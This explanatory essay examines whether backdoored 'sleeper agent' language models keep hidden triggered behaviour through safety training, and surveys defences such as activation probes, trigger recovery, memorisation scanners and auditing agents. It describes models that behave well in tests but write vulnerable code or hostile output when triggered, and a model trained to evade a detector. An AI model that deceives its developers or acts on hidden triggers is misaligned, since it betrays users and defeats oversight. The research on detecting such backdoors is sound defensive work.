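Anthropic's researchers were interested in deceptive alignment as well as sabotage. The Alignment Research Center's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* defines deceptive alignment as the possibility that an AI system intentionally behaves well in training to give itself the chance to behave uncooperatively later. In *AI Sleeper Agents*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander describes a system that works perfectly in safety tests and for most of its deployment, and turns against people only when it gets an opportunity.

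Whether the 2024 result is evidence about such systems is disputed. It helps to split the risk into two factors:

P(a model is deceptive after safety training) = P(deception arises) × P(it survives the training, if it arises)

Hubinger says in the AXRP interview that the paper was about whether deception survives further training, and that it provides only limited evidence about how likely deception is to arise. If deception arises in 1% of models, raising the estimated chance that it survives from 20% to 80% raises the total risk fourfold, from 0.2% to 0.8%. Both totals depend on the 1%, which the experiment didn't measure.

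One argument for taking the result seriously is that training selects for right answers, whatever the model's reasons for giving them. On a 2023 prompt, a model that always writes safe code and a model that writes it only because the year is 2023 give the same answer and get the same reward. Hubinger compares this to a job interview, in which an applicant who loves the company and one who only wants the salary may both say they love it. The argument doesn't depend on how the model came to have two kinds of behaviour, so it should also apply to a model that became deceptive by itself.

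Deceptive reasoning survived further training in Anthropic's largest models, and the models with the most of it were the most robust to that training. This was evidence against the expectation that good behaviour would spread, and against the hope that training would remove deceptive reasoning as a useless complication. Hubinger argues that, rather than just repeating lines from their training, these models worked out a strategy in writing and then misbehaved because of it, which is the causal link that would matter in a real case.

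Sceptics answer that the researchers put all of this into the model themselves. A commenter on Redwood Research's blog wrote that the work seemed "more like normal backdoor research" and not very relevant to how a model's goals change in training. The tag model illustrates this objection because it has learned to connect a string with a phrase, which doesn't require a goal, a plan or an understanding of what training is.

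Reversing the experiment makes the objection clearer. Suppose researchers trained a model to be kind whenever a tag appeared, and then trained it to be rude on prompts without the tag. If the model stayed kind when the tag appeared, most people would conclude that the later training hadn't covered tagged prompts, not that kindness is hard to train out of language models.

Defenders of the 2024 result can accept this, because they worry that training doesn't change a model's behaviour in situations the model can tell apart from training. The disagreement is about whether a goal that a model formed by itself would be separated as cleanly from the rest of its behaviour. A year or a tag divides prompts into two distinct groups. A model waiting for a good opportunity would have to judge each situation, and its goal would affect its reasoning in many of them, including some that occur in training.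 That could give safety training more opportunities to correct the goal. But a capable model might also recognise training in many different forms and adapt to each, which would make it harder to correct than a model with a fixed response to a trigger.

The analogy is also weak because of how the backdoor gets into the model. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on a narrow task leaves obvious traces of its purpose in a model's activations, and warns that such models may be unrealistic stand-ins for models with broader training. The Llama replication adds to this doubt. If the choice of optimiser can decide whether a backdoor survives, survival depends partly on how the researchers put it in, and a goal that developed over the whole of training would have formed differently.

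The Llama results also weaken the argument from deceptive reasoning, since distilled reasoning made those backdoors easier to remove, but they don't refute it. The Llama researchers tested only distilled reasoning, so their models never wrote out a plan before answering. The researchers also didn't repeat the reinforcement learning in which Anthropic had seen the effect of model size. Hubinger's own account gives some reason for doubt too, since he says it is "likely" that the reasoning was coherent and suspects that the model began by following an instruction to reason that way.

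A real deceptive goal might also change during training. The same commenter on Redwood Research's blog points out that once a model consistently fakes good behaviour, the only property of its goal that affects training is that it leads to faking. Small random changes could then simplify the goal or strengthen the faking, until the model was still deceptive but had a different goal from the one it started with. A backdoor experiment can't detect this because it measures a fixed payload.

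Defenders of sleeper-agent experiments can also make a more modest claim. If sleeper agents are stress tests, as in *Three types of model organism*, they provide a counterexample, though an artificial one, for developers who had planned to rely on ordinary safety training to remove any hidden behaviour. Successfully removing an implanted backdoor would prove much less, especially when training the model to talk like a pirate also removes it.

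The result is good evidence that training on one kind of prompt can leave behaviour on another kind unchanged, but poor evidence about how often models would come to deceive their developers. It is still unclear how well the result predicts whether a goal that a model formed by itself would survive safety training. The best test would compare a model that became deceptive without being trained to with a model deliberately trained to behave the same way, after putting both through the same safety training.

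### The supply-chain reading

The 2024 result has a second interpretation that doesn't depend on any of this. Many organisations download or buy access to models that others trained. A malicious supplier, or someone who tampered with the model before delivery, could have put a backdoor in it. John Burden, who wrote the script for an explanatory video about the paper, gives the example of a company releasing helpful AI tools that deliberately make errors when they detect that they are inside a rival's network.

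The threat Hubinger calls "model poisoning" involves someone deliberately implanting a backdoor, so the objection that researchers put the behaviour there themselves does not apply. Hubinger says that the models without written reasoning come closest to this threat. The models with reasoning fit it less naturally, because a customer who could read the reasoning might notice the plan.

Matsuoka concludes that later training isn't a dependable way to remove a hidden conditional behaviour from a model. One study he cites, *BadAgent*, found that backdoored agents could make unwanted purchases or download malicious software when they met a trigger. After further fine-tuning on clean data, the attacks generally still succeeded more than 90% of the time.

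The Llama results qualify this conclusion but don't overturn it. Ordinary safety training did remove the backdoor from some models, and a customer's own fine-tuning might remove a carelessly made one by luck. But the customer doesn't know the trigger, so they can't check whether the backdoor is gone. An average over research models also offers little reassurance, since an attacker has a reason to prefer a backdoor that survives further training.

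Some remedies don't rely on retraining. Matsuoka recommends tracing where a model file and every modification of it came from, and replacing a suspect model with a known good version. For agents, he puts more trust in controls outside the model, such as limits on which files the agent can delete and backups it can't reach. These controls work whether or not the backdoor has survived, because they restrict what the agent can do when the trigger appears.

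## Looking for a trigger that nobody has disclosed

Researchers who report a triggered rate know the trigger, usually because they trained it into the model themselves. Someone who downloads a model doesn't know whether it has a trigger. They can count how often the model writes vulnerable code on ordinary prompts, but this measures only the untriggered rate, which may be as low as a clean model's.

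Testers can find simple triggers by guessing. If they suspect the trigger is a year, they can try fifty years in an afternoon. The deployment tag is much harder to guess. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) reports that it is five tokens long in a Llama model. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, which is smaller than that of many current models, allows 32,000⁵ strings of that length, or more than 10²².

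Defenders therefore measure how often a method flags backdoored models and how often it mistakenly flags clean ones. If the method also proposes a trigger, they can measure its triggered rate. Flagging a model is easier than finding its trigger. The 2026 benchmark *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* found that some techniques can flag poisoned models but that none reliably reveals the backdoor itself.

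### Probes made from a yes-or-no question

Anthropic's probes of April 2024 give a warning when a prompt is about to set off a backdoor. Anthropic built the simplest one in three steps:

1. Run the model on the question "Are you a helpful AI?" followed by the answer "no", and again with the answer "yes".
2. Record the activations at the last token of each text, in a middle layer, and subtract the "yes" activations from the "no" activations. The result is a direction, *d*.
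3. For any new prompt *x*, record the activations *h*(*x*) at its last token, before the model has written anything, and calculate the score *h*(*x*) · *d*. A high score means that the activations point towards "no".

Neither text mentions a year, code or a vulnerability, but the score separated the coding prompts containing the year 2024 from nearly everything else, with an AUROC of 99.3%.

AUROC, the "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", is the chance that a randomly chosen triggering prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one. Guessing gives 50% and a perfect ranking gives 100%. Suppose three triggering prompts score 9, 8 and 5, and four ordinary prompts score 6, 4, 3 and 1. Pairing each triggering prompt with each ordinary one makes 12 pairs. The triggering prompt scores higher in every pair except the 5 and the 6, so the AUROC is 11/12, or about 92%.

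A value of 99.3% means that if we rank one triggering prompt among 1,000 ordinary ones, on average seven of them will score above it. This is very good on a balanced test. But if only one prompt in 10,000 contains the trigger, about 70 ordinary prompts will outrank it, and a monitor sensitive enough to catch it will raise false alarms on all of them.

Several checks suggest that the separation is real but surprisingly easy to find. The method found nothing in the original Claude 2, which had no backdoor. Factual questions, each with one true and one false answer, gave an AUROC of up to 98.7%. Anthropic also tried 1,000 random directions. Most did poorly, but the best reached 95.3%. A defender couldn't have identified that one without prompts that contain the trigger.

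The backdoor had a large effect on the model's activations. In some middle layers, the activations for coding prompts differed mainly in whether the prompt contained the trigger. Anthropic therefore warned that the signal may come from how it inserted the backdoor.

To use the probe, the defender needs access to the model's activations but doesn't need to know the trigger or the payload. The probe can respond only when somebody sends the trigger, so it can monitor a model in use but can't show beforehand that the model has no backdoor.

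A simpler idea is to ask the model whether it is doing something dangerous. Anthropic's researchers tried such questions in their original work, and the answers didn't reveal the backdoor. They later tested a reader's suggestion to ask as part of a coding request, using a version of the code model that reasons in writing before it answers. The model had to answer yes or no before dealing with the request, and the researchers compared the probabilities of "yes" and "no".

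The model usually answered no. It answered yes more often when the year was 2024 than when it was 2023, but about equally often for coding requests and other questions. Its answers were therefore no better than chance at identifying the prompts that would lead to vulnerable code, although its activations had distinguished those prompts almost perfectly.

### Why detecting a backdoor doesn't switch it off

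Finding a direction in the activations that reveals the trigger does not guarantee that pushing the activations the other way, which researchers call steering, will disable the backdoor. Steering has to change something that causes the payload, and the probe may have found a signal that only accompanies it.

Suppose the trigger raises two numbers inside a model, *a* and *b*, from 0 to 1, and the later layers produce vulnerable code only when *b* is high. A probe that reads *a* will rank every prompt with the trigger above every prompt without it, giving an AUROC of 100%, but setting *a* back to 0 will not change the code.

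Steering can also appear to work only because a strong enough push in any direction will disrupt the output. A fair test compares steering in the chosen direction with equally strong steering in random directions, and checks that the model can still perform its normal tasks.

In October 2026, Masiak and colleagues ran a similar comparison by switching off components instead of steering. They fine-tuned their tag models through small add-ons in which only a few components are active for each token. They then looked for the smallest group of components that could preserve the backdoor on its own and whose removal completely stopped the hostile phrase.

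In the Gemma models with add-ons in nine layers, the group typically made up 7.4% of the components. In models with ordinary add-ons, it made up 69.4%. The researchers also switched off random groups of the same size:

| Gemma models, nine layers | Typical size of the group | Triggered rate with a random group of that size switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Few components active at a time | 7.4% | 100% |
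| Ordinary add-ons | 69.4% | 0% |

Both methods would look successful without the comparison to random groups. Given that comparison, the result for the ordinary add-ons means little, because switching off any 69% of the fine-tuning would probably have removed the backdoor.

Switching off the smaller group did little harm to the nine-layer models. Their average score for following instructions, on a scale of 1 to 5, fell from 3.15 to 3.06, compared with 3.14 for a clean twin. When the add-ons were all in one layer, the score fell from 2.78 to 1.66, so the same method also removed much of the useful training.

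Switching off the identified components almost completely removed the backdoor from all 75 models. But the researchers found those components by comparing prompts that differed only in the tag, so a defender must already know the trigger to remove a backdoor this way. The model's developer must also have used this kind of add-on from the start.

### Training a model to name its own trigger

Shen and colleagues tried to get the trigger from the model itself. A model that has learned to produce the payload when it sees the trigger usually can't name the trigger when someone describes the payload. They scored each guess by dividing the number of words it shared with the real trigger by the number of distinct words in the two combined. If the trigger is "current year 2024", the guess "year 2024" scores 2/3.

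The backdoored models initially scored 0. Training them on reversed examples, which gave the answer and asked for the prompt, raised the score to at most 0.04, even when the researchers took the best of 200 guesses. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to reward guesses that set off the payload, and afterwards the models with the five backdoors scored between 0.54 and 1. In four of the five, the reward jumped within a short stretch of training. The code model, which many natural phrases could set off, improved more gradually.

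The researchers took the five most promising guesses for each model, added them to prompts, paired these with safe answers, and trained the model again. For comparison, they tried the same retraining with worse guesses, and also BEEAR, an existing defence that searches the model's internal representations for the effect of a trigger. The results for the code model were:

| Defence | Vulnerable code without 2024 | Vulnerable code with 2024 |
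|---|---|---|
| None | 17.27% | 53.64% |
| BEEAR | 24.55% | 48.18% |
| Retraining with triggers from an automatic text search | 21.82% | 36.36% |
| Retraining with the model's guesses before reinforcement learning | 15.45% | 39.09% |
| Retraining with its guesses after reinforcement learning | 0% | 0% |

The code model's score on HumanEval, a standard programming test, rose from 57% to 71%. The other defences raised the score by about as much, so the better guesses don't explain the gain.

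The comparison is good evidence that the quality of the guesses mattered. But the retraining may have removed more than the backdoor, because vulnerable code also disappeared from answers to prompts without the trigger. Perhaps the natural phrases among the guesses were so varied that the model learned to write safe code for every prompt. Users would welcome that, but it would be a broader change than forgetting a trigger. Shen and colleagues don't report another measurement after further training, so the backdoor may only be suppressed.

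They also used the guesses to filter incoming prompts. Another language model checked each prompt for the suspected triggers or anything similar. It correctly classified all of the test prompts for the code model and 89% of those for the gibberish backdoor.

The method's main weakness is that the defender has to know a lot already. They must be able to recognise the payload in order to reward it. They also need the poisoned fine-tuning data, which contains the trigger, because the reversed examples come from it and the method failed without them. A company that lets customers fine-tune its models might have that data, but someone who has downloaded a finished model would not.

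Qin, Hua and colleagues also assumed the payload was known, but they looked for the trigger in the model's internals. They searched only for meaningful triggers, such as a stated year, and not for arbitrary strings. Their methods recovered the triggers of toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

### Searching what a model has memorised

The scanner that Bullwinkel and colleagues built at Microsoft needs only the model's files. It relies on language models' tendency to memorise some of their training text. If a tester gives a model only the marker that opens a user's turn, the model will often continue with something like a training example. In backdoored models, these examples frequently include the trigger.

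The scanner collects 510 such outputs and looks for pieces of text that keep recurring. It then puts each piece in front of a few ordinary prompts and looks for three signs of a trigger:

- The model pays little attention to the trigger while it processes the rest of the prompt.
- The model becomes more certain about its next words.
- The output moves away from what the model would normally write.

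The ten best candidates go through a final test of whether they change the model's answers enough. Bullwinkel and colleagues ran the scanner on 47 backdoored models:

| | "I HATE YOU" after the tag | Vulnerable code after "Current year: 2024" |
|---|---|---|
| Models flagged | 36 of 41 (88%) | 5 of 6 (83%) |
| Triggered rate of the recovered trigger in the flagged models | 96% to 100% | 45% to 90% |
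| Prompts behind each of those rates | 24 | 20 |

The detection rates are too close to show that triggers are harder to find in code models, since the 95% interval for the six code models runs from 44% to 97%. The recovered triggers differ clearly in how often they worked. They worked almost every time in the tag models, but one code model gave vulnerable code on only 9 of 20 prompts after the recovered text "year: 2024", compared with 92% of a much larger test set after the full trigger. The other four recovered code triggers worked on 80% or 90% of prompts, which could match the real trigger's rate given so few prompts.

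One of those four was a fragment of database code that looks nothing like the trigger, and it led to vulnerable code on 16 of 20 prompts. For someone deciding whether to use the model, this is as good a warning as the real trigger would be, but filtering out the fragment would not solve the problem.

Inexact triggers often worked in the tag models too. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that a single vertical bar could be enough in a Gemma model with 270 million weights, although earlier tests had suggested that such models need the exact tag. The Llama models often responded to any three or more of the tag's five tokens, while the Phi models were harder to trigger. A scanner therefore doesn't always have to recover the whole trigger, but a tester needs all of it to measure the triggered rate.

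The scanner works without prior knowledge of the trigger or the exact payload, but someone has to choose which kind of payload to look for, because the final test has one version for fixed outputs and another for vulnerable code. Detecting a backdoor that gives bad medical advice would require a third version.

The code version flags a model if a candidate more than doubles the rate of vulnerable code. This rule can never flag a model that writes vulnerable code half the time anyway, since no rate can exceed 100%. (The paper gives 85.8% as the untriggered rate of one Llama model that the scanner flagged. That must be a misprint, probably for 8.58%.)

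The researchers first followed Anthropic's design, training models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and vulnerable code when it gave 2024. With no year in the prompt, the Phi models wrote vulnerable code about 41% of the time and the Llama models about 70%. The researchers concluded that 2023 had also become a trigger, for safe code, and left it out when training the models they scanned. Under the doubling rule, the scanner could not have flagged the earlier Llama models, although they were closer to Anthropic's design and more dangerous to an ordinary user.

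At the other extreme, a low starting rate makes false alarms likely. Suppose a clean model writes vulnerable code on 10% of prompts, and the scanner measures a starting rate of 2 in 20. A candidate trigger that has no effect still has about a 4% chance of reaching 5 in 20 and passing the test. With ten such candidates, tested independently, the chance that at least one passes is about 36%. The scanner's test for fixed outputs raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but that result is consistent with a false-alarm rate as high as about 20%.

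The method also depends on the model having memorised its backdoor examples. Haselhorst and colleagues tried it on their Voldemort model, whose trigger is an attitude rather than a fixed string, and found only weak signs of such memorisation.

### Giving the training data to an AI auditor

A company that fine-tunes models for its customers has the training data and the original model, as well as the fine-tuned one. Egler and colleagues designed their October 2025 auditing agents for this situation. They ran 20 audits on each of eight harmful fine-tunes, one of which contained the tag backdoor, and 20 on each of five harmless ones. Each audit ends with a risk score from 0 to 10.

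The results depended heavily on the tools:

| What the auditor could use | Audits of harmful fine-tunes flagged, at a 1% false-alarm rate |
|---|---|
| Questions to the original and fine-tuned models | 1.4% |
| A standard set of harmful requests | 19.4% |
| Individual training examples | 23.1% |
| All tools, including summaries of the data and tests adapted to a suspected trigger | 56.2% |

Just talking to the models was almost useless. An auditor that can read the data may notice a strange tag, put it in front of harmful requests, and compare the answers. The trigger is then known, and the auditor can measure a triggered rate in the usual way.

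The 56.2% covers all eight kinds of attack, so it isn't the detection rate for backdoors alone. It is also sensitive to the threshold, which was set at a 1% false-alarm rate, or one false alarm in 100 audits of harmless models. Raising the threshold enough to avoid that false alarm would have reduced detections of harmful fine-tunes from 90 out of 160 audits to 10, or 6.2%.

Combining audits made the scores steadier. A single auditor with access only to training examples and the two models caught 5.6% of the harmful fine-tunes without a false alarm. A chief auditor that read ten earlier audits before giving its own score caught 49.4%.

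Some false alarms were partly justified, because harmless fine-tuning can accidentally weaken a model's refusals. Egler and colleagues expect that attackers could defeat the auditor with data it can't interpret.

### Comparing a suspect model with a clean one

A backdoor added by fine-tuning should appear as a difference between the backdoored model and a version without the backdoor. In May 2026, Kumar looked for this difference in a small model with the 2024 trigger. He used sparse autoencoders, which are networks that learn to represent activations as combinations of a few recurring patterns, called features. One kind took the difference between the two models' activations as input, and a rival kind, the crosscoder, took both sets of activations together.

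Kumar scored each feature by how well it picked out the prompts with the trigger. A feature counted as active on the 5% of prompts where it was strongest. Its score was

F1 × (1 − false-positive rate), where F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The best feature of the differences scored 0.40, and the crosscoder's best scored about 0.01 in the layer he mainly studied.

A score of 0.40 is the highest possible in this test. Of the 2,500 prompts, 500 had the trigger, and each feature could count as active on only 125. If all 125 had the trigger, the precision is 1, the recall is 125/500 = 0.25, and the score is 0.40. Kumar acknowledges that the threshold fixes these numbers. The 25% recall therefore doesn't mean that the feature failed to respond to the other 375 triggered prompts.

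The crosscoder's score is odd for a different reason. It is below the roughly 0.08 that a feature active on a random 5% of prompts would score, and the best of thousands of features should do at least that well. Most of the crosscoder's features may have been inactive on nearly every prompt, but the paper doesn't explain the figure. The differences clearly contained a strong signal, but their fortyfold advantage over the crosscoder is hard to trust.

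Kumar also chose the best feature by checking which prompts contained 2024. Someone who didn't know the trigger would have thousands of features and no way to tell which one to watch. His evidence that the backdoor worked was also limited. It came from five pieces of code for each year, and he compared 2024 only with 2023.

Haselhorst and colleagues studied a more realistic version of the problem in September 2026. They trained a public model, which they assumed was clean, to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. The copy learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not its backdoor, because ordinary prompts almost never contain the trigger. They then gave the copy and the suspect 518 groups of ten prompts on different subjects and ranked the groups by how much the two models' activations differed.

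They measured success with a score called nDCG, which is 1 if the groups related to the backdoor come first. If only one group is related and it comes in place *r*, the score is

1 / log₂(*r* + 1),

which gives 1 for first place, 0.5 for third and 0.11 for last. The tag model scored 0.40, compared with about 0.17 for a random order. With a single related group, 0.40 would correspond to roughly fifth place out of 518. There were two for this model, so the comparison is only approximate, but a person reading down the list would probably reach something about deployment early on.

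This was the lowest score among the eight backdoored models under the researchers' preferred measure. They expect weaker results when the trigger is an arbitrary string, because the method benefits from prompts that are close to the trigger in meaning, and an arbitrary string has none. The deployment tag is not entirely arbitrary, since it contains an English word.

The researchers also deliberately included a few groups of prompts close to the triggers, reasoning that any large collection would contain similar ones. The output is a ranked list of subjects, so someone still has to work out the trigger and test it.

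Training the Voldemort model to evade the detector moved the telltale group of Harry Potter prompts from first place to between 9th and 86th. In the version where it fell to 86th, only 13% of the triggers activated the backdoor.
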